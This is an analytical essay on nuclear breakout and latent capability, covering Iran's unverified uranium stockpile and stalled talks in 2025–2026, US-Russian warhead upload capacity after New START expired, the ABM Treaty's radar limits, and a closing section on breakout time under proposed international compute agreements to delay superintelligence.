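Iran first enriched uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. It had 43.1 kilograms of this material by June 2022 and 408.6 kilograms by 17 May 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board dated 4 June, estimates that the stock had reached 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that stock. The agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records.

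In those last four weeks Iran added about 32 kilograms, three times its monthly average since mid-2022 and roughly the amount Iran Watch considers enough for one weapon. Its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium fell by 90 kilograms over the same weeks, so Iran was probably using that uranium as feed.

Published counts of how many bombs the 60 percent stock could supply vary because they assume different amounts of material per weapon. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, so Grossi spoke of as many as ten bombs in PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, adding that this did not mean Iran had one. Iran Watch assumes less material per weapon and counts 13. Iran also had about six tonnes of gas enriched to no more than 5 percent, enough for about 14 more weapons if enriched much further.

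### From the first strikes to the stalled talks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors see it. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors.

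In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany then used snapback to restore UN sanctions, giving Iran 30 days' notice in August. On 9 September, within that period, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The agreement covered every declared site, and Iran promised a report on the bombed ones and the material in them.

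The timing suggests the threat of sanctions had some effect, though not enough to satisfy the Europeans. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, six Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 applied again from 28 September 2025. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. Iran calls their return null and void. The JCPOA had removed the legal support for a ban on enrichment. The resolutions' return restored that support for Washington, but Iran's known enrichment plants were already out of action.

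After the sanctions returned, the Europeans could no longer use snapback as a threat. Inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities in October and November but none to bombed ones. On 12 November the agency reported that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

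Iran and the United States then held indirect talks early in 2026, with Oman as mediator. Grossi attended rounds in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the two sides planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strike. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to Iran's heavy-water plant.

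A shaky ceasefire was in place by early June. The fullest public account of what followed is *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of the IAEA's November report. On 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would settle what happened to Iran's enriched uranium, including by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. A week later, Pandey (2026) reported in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* that Grossi expected inspectors to return under the memorandum's terms.

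Inspectors did not return to the bombed sites. Araghchi has since said that fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement, and Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), Iran gave inspectors no access to its nuclear facilities over the summer. In September, the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran then let inspectors back into only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

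By 21 November the talks had stalled. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* relays an Al Arabiya report, based on one unnamed source, that mediators could not rule out a return to war. It is unclear how much the two governments were discussing nuclear matters. Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) reports that on 15 November Iran's foreign ministry denied holding recent nuclear talks or planning to reduce enrichment for a deal. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, a newsletter from early December, reports that Iran will not negotiate about its programme until the war has formally ended.

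### What inspectors could not verify in November 2026

In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the main findings. The agency does not know the size, condition or location of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The figure of 440.9 kilograms, which officials and newspapers still use, is for the stock as of 13 June 2025. Since then, the bombing may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved some before or after the attacks.

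The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 its inspectors had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months. Safeguards have therefore stopped giving the warning they are meant to give, although being unable to rule out diversion is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

The best public guess is that much of the uranium is still at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its gas enriched to 20 and 60 percent in tunnels. Grossi said in March that his agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was there. In February the agency had seen regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images, but the images did not show whether the vehicles were clearing debris, strengthening the entrance or moving cylinders.

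The plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 may be in the same tunnels. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), a Reuters report, says that diplomats believe it is, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material. Iran says that the plant was attacked in 2025. The plant may equally be an empty hall, but if it holds working centrifuges close to the 60 percent stock, Iran could enrich that stock further without first moving it across the country.

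Iran's refusal to discuss this plant is harder to excuse than its refusal to open the others. In February the IAEA offered to examine the plant's design elsewhere, such as at the offices of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. The offer removed the practical objections about access and safety, since nobody would have had to enter a bombed tunnel, but Iran still did not agree. It may have feared that the drawings would help an attacker.

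Iran blames the attacks for the loss of continuity of knowledge. Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, who told the board that Iran would not accept being bombed while also facing demands for detailed information. This explanation fits June 2025, when inspectors left because of the bombing, but they had already lost the ability to monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021.

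The four Western governments answered at the November board meeting by citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors from the sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's position has since hardened. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections unless it first condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*.

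### A breakout estimate without inputs

Before the strikes, analysts could find the size of Iran's uranium stock and the number of installed centrifuges in IAEA reports. The table compares what was known then with the position in November 2026.

| Input | Last reliable information | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium gas | June 2025: 440.9 kg at up to 60%, 184.1 kg at up to 20%, 6,024.4 kg at up to 5% | Amount, form and location unknown |
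| Installed centrifuges | May 2025: about 18,000 running, and nearly 4,000 idle advanced machines | Number of survivors unknown |
| Centrifuges made but never installed | February 2021 | Unknown |
| Enrichment plants | June 2025: three working, one newly declared | Three destroyed or badly damaged, one not located |
| Set-up time | Always an assumption | Unknown, and possibly the longest part |

How quickly Iran could produce material for a weapon depends mainly on whether it can reach its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium and how many centrifuges survive. On Iran Watch's assumptions, a hidden plant with 1,044 advanced centrifuges would need about nine days to make enough material for one weapon from that stock, and about ten months from natural uranium. If an analyst thinks Iran is equally likely to have access to the stock or not, the average is about five months, which would be wrong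 in either case. If few centrifuges survive, both estimates are too short, because Iran would first have to build machines and a plant.

After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch said it was impossible to predict how long Iran would take to enrich enough uranium for a small arsenal, so it published scenarios instead. These range from less than a month to several years, depending on how much uranium and how many centrifuges Iran can recover. Iran's idle centrifuges are one reason the time could be short, since they are less likely than spinning ones to break when the power fails or the ground shakes. Another is that Iran may have stored some centrifuges. If it made only 10 percent more advanced centrifuges than it installed after February 2021, it would have more than 1,300 in storage.

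Each scenario's estimate depends on its assumptions. "Less than a month" means that Iran could finish in that time if most of the uranium and enough centrifuges survived, and if it had already built a plant and installed the centrifuges there. A headline that gives the number without these conditions presents it as a forecast. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so there is no basis for assuming that the middle estimate is the most likely.

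Even a correct scenario would not establish when breakout began. In 17 months, a working hidden plant of this size could have produced enough material for a weapon, even from natural uranium. There is no public evidence that Iran has such a plant, and Iranian officials said in 2025 that the country was no longer enriching. The IAEA had seen no rebuilding at the bombed plants by October 2026, but satellite images of known sites reveal little about whether Iran has a hidden plant elsewhere.

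The time available to respond to an Iranian breakout now depends more on intelligence agencies than on inspectors. The agencies may well detect one early, since the June 2025 strikes showed how thoroughly Israel had penetrated Iran's programme, and digging out buried cylinders would be hard to hide from satellites. Weaponization would also take Iran longer than before, because the strikes killed several senior scientists and damaged the facilities at Isfahan where it could turn uranium gas into metal. This evidence is reason to doubt the shortest scenarios, but it doesn't replace inspection, and a single visit to Isfahan to weigh the cylinders could rule out half of the published scenarios.

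### What Washington demands and what Tehran offers

The main positions of 2026 come from unnamed officials or from one side's account of a private meeting. For February, Radio Svoboda's *Уиткофф* reports what Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff told Fox News, and Mail.ru's *Сделка под авианосцами* relays a Wall Street Journal story. For June, i24NEWS's *US and Iran zero in on four nuclear issues* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting. The autumn positions come from Republic World and The Korea Times' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium*.

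| Issue | Date | Washington | Tehran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | February | None for 10 years | Suspension of up to 3 years |
| | June | Suspension of at least 20 years | Suspension of 10 years |
| | October and November | "Meaningful" cuts in capacity, later a written promise not to resume | Will not give it up, but a "fair" formula is possible |
| Enriched uranium | February | Ship all of it abroad | Hints at sending it to Russia, then offers dilution |
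| | June | Dilution with an active American role | Dilution with Americans as observers only |
| | November | A written guarantee to eliminate it | A negotiated formula, but no export |
| Main nuclear sites | June | Dismantle all three | Keep one open |
| Inspections | June | Anywhere, at any time | No agreement |

Between February and June, Iran raised its offer from three years without enrichment to ten, a length Witkoff says it had earlier refused. The war appears to have caused this change, but Washington doubled its demand to 20 years, so the gap grew from seven years to ten.

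Iran's refusal to export uranium has been more consistent than the hint about Russia suggests. *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites an Iranian official who in February had already ruled out exporting any. The secretary of Iran's security council repeated the refusal in November, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Uranium kept at home remains under Iran's control if the other side breaks a deal. Sending it to Russia would give up the asset before Iran could be sure of receiving what it was promised in return.

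Dilution means mixing enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium. The further Iran dilutes its stock, the more enrichment work it gives up. By the standard formula, with tails of 0.3 percent, producing 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent takes about 55,000 SWU, more than a year's output from Iran's main plants before the strikes. If Iran mixed that stock with natural uranium down to 3.67 percent, it would have almost nine tonnes of reactor-grade material and keep about three-quarters of the work. A first weapon would then need roughly 12 times as much further enrichment as it would from the 60 percent stock. Dilution to the natural level would lose all the work and raise the factor to about 35.

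Oman's foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, said just before the war that Iran had agreed to dilute its uranium to the "lowest possible level", that of natural uranium, and convert it irreversibly into fuel. If he understood the offer correctly, it would have given Washington most of what export would. In June the two sides were discussing dilution of Iran's whole stock, which i24NEWS puts at roughly 11 tons. In its autumn statements, Iran mentions only the most highly enriched uranium, which could leave the six tonnes enriched to up to 5 percent untouched, and does not specify a final level. Whether Iran exports the uranium therefore probably matters less than how far it would dilute the material, how much of the stock it would include and who would monitor the process.

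The two sides also disagree about what Iran would receive and who would act first. Mediafax's *Programul nuclear iranian. Autoritățile din Iran, dispuse să renunțe la îmbogățirea uraniului* reports that in February Eslami made dilution conditional on the lifting of all sanctions. By June American negotiators were offering to release frozen Iranian money in stages as Iran carried out its part, while senior officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards insisted on the release of billions of dollars in frozen assets. By November the two sides were also bargaining over the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed and through which much of the world's oil passes. JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile* describes an Iranian plan, rejected by the United States, in which Washington would meet its commitments on the first day and Iran would reopen the strait on the second.

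Araghchi asked what use an agreement was if the other side would break it two months later. The June memorandum had lasted three weeks. American negotiators can similarly question the value of a promise to eliminate uranium that no inspector has seen since the strikes.

### Uncertainty as leverage

Iran may benefit from not letting anyone count its uranium. If only 100 kilograms survived in usable form, an inspection would show that Iran had far less to offer in negotiations. As long as the amount is unknown, Washington has to bargain as if Iran might have the full 440.9 kilograms.

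However, Iran, unlike an ordinary seller with good stock, has a reason to hide even an intact stock, because an enemy might bomb or seize it. Its silence is therefore not a sign that little survived. According to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, a partisan Iranian report, Tehran believes that Washington can see what inspectors learn and could use it to choose targets.

One of Fuhrmann's routes to latent deterrence also relies on uncertainty, in which an enemy cannot be sure that a state has no weapon. In November Trump mentioned a rumour that Iran was building a dirty bomb, which would spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and promised that the United States would find out and not allow it. His response suggests how this route can fail. Uncertainty about what an enemy has may make a government more careful, but it may also lead it to strike before matters get worse,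 as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

The greater disadvantage for Iran is that uncertainty makes its uranium harder to trade for concessions. Iran cannot win concessions for diluting the stock under supervision while keeping its location and size secret, because inspectors must first find and weigh it. If Iran then declared 380 kilograms and said that the bombs had destroyed the rest, the missing 60 kilograms would be enough for one or two weapons. With the records broken for so long, inspectors might never be able to show whether Iran was telling the truth, and the other side would offer less for a promise it could not fully check.

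### Failed deterrent or surviving asset

Iran's latent capability has a poor record as a deterrent. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, when Iran's breakout time was at its shortest. They attacked again in 2026, when Iran probably still had much of its uranium but no enrichment plant known to work. By Fuhrmann's reasoning, this combination was dangerous because the uranium was enough to alarm Iran's enemies, but Iran had no obvious way to turn it into a bomb quickly once a war began.

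Some evidence suggests that the stock also helped bring on the second attack. Witkoff said that in the first round of talks Iranian negotiators proudly told him they had 460 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for 11 bombs. These figures are consistent with each other, since 460 kilograms at that level is 11 significant quantities, but the reported stock is 19 kilograms larger than the IAEA's estimate. By the end of the second meeting, he had concluded that a fair deal was impossible. If his account is right, Iran tried to use its latency as leverage but persuaded the other side to use force.

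But Witkoff was defending a war that had begun three days earlier, and the Iranian negotiators had not yet given their version. Al-Busaidi, who had mediated the talks, thought a deal was within reach and needed only a little more time. Israel and the United States also had other quarrels with Iran, over its missiles and its support for armed groups, so they could plausibly have gone to war even without the uranium.

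The American effort to deal with the uranium is the strongest evidence that it still has value. In February the United States wanted all of it shipped abroad. In June Trump signed a memorandum that allowed for dilution inside Iran, shortly after Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory to learn what equipment and expertise they would need to remove and dilute the stock. Without the uranium, Iran would have had little nuclear capacity to trade, because its known enrichment plants were in ruins.

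It is hard to say how much of Iran's remaining leverage is nuclear, though. The closed strait hurts other countries every day, while the danger from the uranium may never materialize, and Iran put the strait first in its autumn proposals. Iran also has not gained any lasting benefit from the uranium. The June memorandum collapsed before it produced a final agreement, and by November Washington was again demanding that Iran eliminate its stock and stop enriching. Iran can still bargain with the capacity that survived two rounds of bombing, but it is hard to see what it could get in return that would make up for the wars.

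Araghchi said in November that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now" and that experts were still discussing it. Infobae's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026) reports calls inside Iran to leave the NPT, which Grossi said would be unwise. Inspectors now have access only to Bushehr, so the IAEA would lose little of its current access if Iran withdrew, but Iran would no longer have a treaty obligation to restore the rest.

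## Retained capacity between nuclear-armed states

Governments that already have nuclear weapons also bargain over the weapons they could add. For them, breakout means exceeding an agreed limit faster than the other side can respond, rather than building a first bomb. The danger depends on how much faster one side can move and how much its extra weapons would change the balance. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, cites the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought large arsenals could withstand violations that would be decisive against small ones. Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3 percent to a force of 1,550, but would give their owner a monopoly if all other countries had given up their warheads.

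### Upload capacity and the end of New START

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Many of their missiles can carry more warheads than they do. Upload capacity consists of the empty places on these missiles and the stored warheads that could fill them. Loading those warheads takes much less time than building new missiles.

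New START also capped each side's launchers at 800, including those not deployed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that this cap was meant to prevent breakout, since a side with many spare launchers could have expanded quickly. But the treaty did not limit stored warheads or the empty warhead spaces on deployed missiles.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped exchanging data. In September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, he said "if it expires, it expires". Negotiators reportedly discussed continuing to observe the limits, but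 neither president had agreed to do so when the treaty expired on 5 February. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' strategic weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists published these estimates of what each side could add.

| Force | Possible American increase | American timing | Possible Russian increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | Slowest; several years to refill 50 empty silos | About 400 warheads |
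| Submarine missiles | 800 to 900 in theory, 400 to 500 more realistically | Many months | 200 to 300 warheads |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases | Hundreds of weapons, fairly quickly |

Bombers are the fastest way to add deployed warheads because hundreds of their weapons are already at the bases. New START hardly restrained this route because it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. Submarines take longer because each has to return to port in turn. Loading every missile to capacity would also leave a submarine crew unable to fire a missile with only a few warheads, so the realistic figure is about half the theoretical one.

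About half of the 400 American land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one, which would add about 400 warheads. According to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, some of these missiles would first need a different payload bus, the part that releases warheads towards separate targets. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the American and Russian arsenals could both nearly double, but thinks it highly unlikely that either government would go that far.

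According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could sprint ahead in a race to upload warheads. *Life after New START* (2026), an analysis on the specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, instead predicts that the United States will upload and sees little need for Russia to do so. The two views are compatible because Gottemoeller was describing what Russia could do, while the analysis addresses what Russia would want to do.

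Even if Russia quickly put another 700 warheads on its missiles, it would probably gain little militarily, because they would not let it find and destroy American submarines at sea. The United States could take a year to respond and remain able to retaliate throughout. The greater danger is that each side will assume the worst about the other. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they can't easily show how many warheads a missile carries. American officials judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024, but without inspections they could not be sure.

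### Limiting the part that takes longest to build

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Its supporters feared that such defences would lead both sides to build more missiles to overcome them. In a crisis, a government might also be tempted to strike first if it thought its defences could stop the enemy's few surviving missiles.

A nationwide defence needs interceptor missiles and large radars to track incoming warheads and guide the interceptors. The radars take years to build and are easy to see by satellite, so limiting them gives the other side early notice. If, hypothetically, the radars take six years and the interceptors two, a country that can build both at the same time needs six years starting from nothing, but only two if it already has the radars. A ban on the radars therefore adds four years of warning, even if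 nobody can monitor the interceptor factories.

But both countries also wanted large radars to warn them of an attack. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, as described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. Radars there could detect approaching missiles but were poorly placed to guide a defence of the interior.

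In the 1980s American officials discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. In July 1988 Colin Powell, then national security adviser, sent President Reagan a staff paper, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. According to the paper, all the agencies' experts agreed that the radar ban was essential to the treaty because radar construction gave years of warning. Most thought the work already done at Krasnoyarsk had used up some of that time. Twenty senators argued in a letter that the site, near many missile bases, made sense for managing a defence but gave at least six minutes less warning of an attack.

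The officials disagreed about whether to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States a legal right to suspend the treaty. No agency wanted to suspend it, and the administration had no specific military response in mind. They had time to argue because a single unfinished radar did not give the Soviet Union a working defence. The Soviet government said it had stopped construction, and in 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar. The radar ban worked well in that it left enough time to detect a breach and respond, though improving relations between the two countries also did much to bring about the settlement.

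New START's cap on launchers used the same principle, since a new missile submarine takes years to build. It gave less protection because the United States and Russia could expand their deployed arsenals by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles.

### Deterrence without assembled weapons

Upload capacity makes it safer for a government to deploy fewer weapons, because it can redeploy the others if relations worsen. American governments have also applied this reasoning to stored warheads. Ford recounts that a 1994 review reduced deployed forces but kept a reserve as insurance, and that a 2010 review said modernised weapons facilities would allow cuts in the reserve. Proposals for virtual arsenals go further and raise the possibility that the ability to rebuild weapons could replace finished ones altogether.

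The idea appeared as early as 1946, when the American government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. The proposed international authority could not have defended a plant against its host country, so the report recommended distributing plants among the major powers. Any government that seized the plants on its territory would know that others could seize theirs.

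Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, developed the idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He proposed that countries abolish nuclear weapons but stay in an agreed state of readiness to make them again, so that "factory would deter factory". If one country cheated, the others would rebuild. The cheater would soon face nuclear-armed rivals again and lose the benefits of disarmament, so it would have little reason to cheat.

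Schell's scheme needs no world government to enforce it. It also eases the commitment problem, because each country keeps its own means of responding to a broken promise. Schell acknowledged in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, that if Russia cheated, only a return to nuclear arms could stop it.

In 1997, the political scientist Michael Mazarr proposed a less drastic version in which countries would keep missiles, guidance equipment, fissile material and even warheads, but store them separately. They could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks, much faster than a country that kept only factories and knowledge could build them.

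The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz objected that only finished weapons deter. An aggressor could seize a city before its victim had rebuilt its weapons, then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to get it back. Ford adds that the threat to rebuild deters only a government that wants to be the sole nuclear power. A country afraid of a neighbour's much stronger army might prefer that both have the bomb. These objections apply even when every country can rebuild equally fast, and advocates of virtual arsenals have no good answer to either.

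### The race to rearm

Thomas Schelling made the best-known objection in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), writing that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." Once a major war seemed likely, he argues, every capable government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, and would rush to do the same. The first to finish might attack its enemy's weapons plants, or demand under threat of attack that the enemy stop rebuilding and admit inspectors.

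The usual reply is that going first gains little if both sides can rebuild equally fast and neither can destroy the other's capacity to rebuild. A simple example with invented numbers tests it. Suppose countries A and B have dismantled all their weapons, and each would notice the other rebuilding after ten days and begin at once. The time for which the country that starts first is the only one armed is:

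monopoly = detection delay + rival's rebuilding time − its own rebuilding time

A negative answer means that the rival finishes first.

| Rebuilding times | Who starts | A's first weapon | B's first weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60 days, B 60 days | A | Day 60 | Day 70 | A alone is armed for 10 days |
| A 30 days, B 90 days | A | Day 30 | Day 100 | A alone is armed for 70 days |
| A 30 days, B 90 days | B | Day 40 | Day 90 | A alone is armed for 50 days |

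If both states rebuild equally fast, A's only advantage is the ten days B took to notice. Suppose A finishes another weapon each week and each weapon can destroy one site. A would have two weapons before B had any. It could keep its monopoly by destroying B's assembly sites if there were only two, but if there were twenty, B could still build weapons at the other eighteen, and A would face a nuclear-armed enemy it had just attacked. Equal speed therefore protects B only if its capacity to rebuild can survive an attack.

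If rebuilding times are unequal, A could finish ten weapons, enough to destroy half of B's twenty sites, before B had its first. A would also have ten weeks to make threats. B could win by starting first only if it hid the work, and it would have to rebuild for 60 days without A noticing just to finish on the same day. The slower country therefore has the stronger reason to cheat in secret or to start rebuilding at the first rumour of trouble. The faster country knows this, so it has reason to suspect even routine maintenance.

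So the reply answers part of Schelling's objection. Equal and survivable capacity removes most of the reason to attack during the race, but not the reason to race. A government that waits still risks ten days of vulnerability, so in a serious crisis both would probably start rearming. If their capacity survived, both would end up armed, roughly as they were before disarming. Schelling suggested that rivals might agree to rearm together, each building a minimum deterrent monitored by the inspectors who had been verifying disarmament.

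Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that governments would plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford doubts this, because a government that was losing a war, or that could prevent its enemy from rearming, might be strongly tempted to do so. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, questions Schelling's assumption that the appeal of nuclear weapons would be irresistible in a crisis. Schelling's own essay provides some evidence for that doubt, as it lists about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. But few of those wars threatened the survival of the nuclear-armed country, so they are weak evidence about the kind of war that worried Schelling.

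The capacity to rebuild would be difficult to protect. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested dispersing it in deep tunnels. Ford replies that a country would have to protect a whole system, including storage sites, assembly plants, missiles, transport and communications, and that losing one of these might disable the rest. Schelling similarly argued that if warheads were stored away from their missiles, an enemy could attack the missiles, the warheads or the routes between them. Inspectors would also have to visit the sites to confirm that the two sides' capacities were equal, and each side would learn where to aim. This is an especially severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

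Schell and others have argued that missile defences might protect a country while it rebuilt its nuclear arsenal, because a cheat would have only a few, possibly untested, weapons. But if the cheat also had defences, they might stop the small force its victim rebuilt. The ABM Treaty's drafters had a similar concern.

Short rebuilding times make a balance easier to keep. If state B rebuilds 10 percent more slowly than state A, it finishes one day later when A needs ten days, but more than ten weeks later when A needs two years. A short rebuilding time also reduces the value of a few hidden weapons, because their owner's monopoly ends once the others have rebuilt. Mazarr's separated components are better than Schell's factories in both respects. But they leave the world's arsenals almost intact, and they give diplomats only days or weeks to stop a race once it has begun.

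## Breakout time in proposed compute agreements

Some researchers fear that AI companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. An international agreement to delay it would probably share a problem with nuclear arms control. Countries would keep the means to break the agreement, because governments are unlikely to destroy the chips, models and research teams that their economies use. The agreement would stop some training, the process that gives a model its abilities, but any country could resume it. The others would then have to respond before the forbidden training finished.

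No government appears to have adopted a binding cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper from November, still treats such caps as proposals.

The proposals concentrate on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to verify, partly because the most advanced models require it. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay, compares chips with fissile material. Each is a single physical input that accounts for most of the danger and also has valuable civilian uses. But in one respect a compute agreement between the United States and China would be more like New START than the JCPOA, because each country would restrain itself in return for the other's restraint. Under the JCPOA, Iran agreed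 to limits with governments that already had what it was giving up.

### What the proposals stop and what they keep

The most detailed text is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs, and groups of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

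| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping or networking more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at declared, monitored sites |

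The draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Its main limit is lower than the training compute used for some models that already existed in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under this draft, companies could still own their data centres and run existing models for customers, and factories could make more chips if inspectors tracked each one. Only members could buy chips or operate large groups of them, which would give other countries a reason to join. The NPT similarly promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that accepted inspection.

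The retained chips would also be a form of insurance for the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also acknowledge the objection that keeping chips makes breakout time too short, and write that a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories. They chose the more permissive version because it preserves the benefits of existing AI and seems easier to agree on. To compensate, their agreement would have countries gather chips at sites that other countries could watch and, if necessary, disable. It would also allow a cap on yearly chip production.

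Negotiators can also choose a breakout time first and derive the limits from it. A proposal published online before the summit between President Trump and President Xi in September 2026 does this, using the JCPOA's one-year target as its model. It defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself autonomously or help someone carry out a biological attack. Countries could keep a model only if a skilled, well-funded team would need an estimated two to three years or more to build dangerous AI from it. Because such estimates are so uncertain, the wide margin is meant to keep the true figure at a year or more.

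Negotiators could trade limits on models against limits on chips, much as the JCPOA's negotiators traded one nuclear limit against another. A pause that allowed a strong model and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that allowed a weaker model and twice as many chips. A country could therefore keep more chips if it deleted its best models. If someone published a better training method, the body overseeing the pause could tighten either limit.

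According to that proposal, self-improving AI may be only one to two years away at the current pace, so a simple freeze would probably miss the target. Deleting the leading companies' private models would help, but anyone could start again from the best downloadable models, which by its estimate are six to eight months behind. Gaining more time would require reducing the number of chips.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would let countries keep the most. In this detailed scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the announcement post, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction and say that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the schedule. The two countries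 pause new models in 2029 but keep using existing ones. Models then improve in stages to the level of top human experts by 2035 and stay there until 2040, while researchers work on making AI reliably safe.

Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. During that decade people would keep most of AI's economic benefits, which would give governments a reason to stay in the deal. Kokotajlo similarly told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". Under the deal, all AI research would be public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders.

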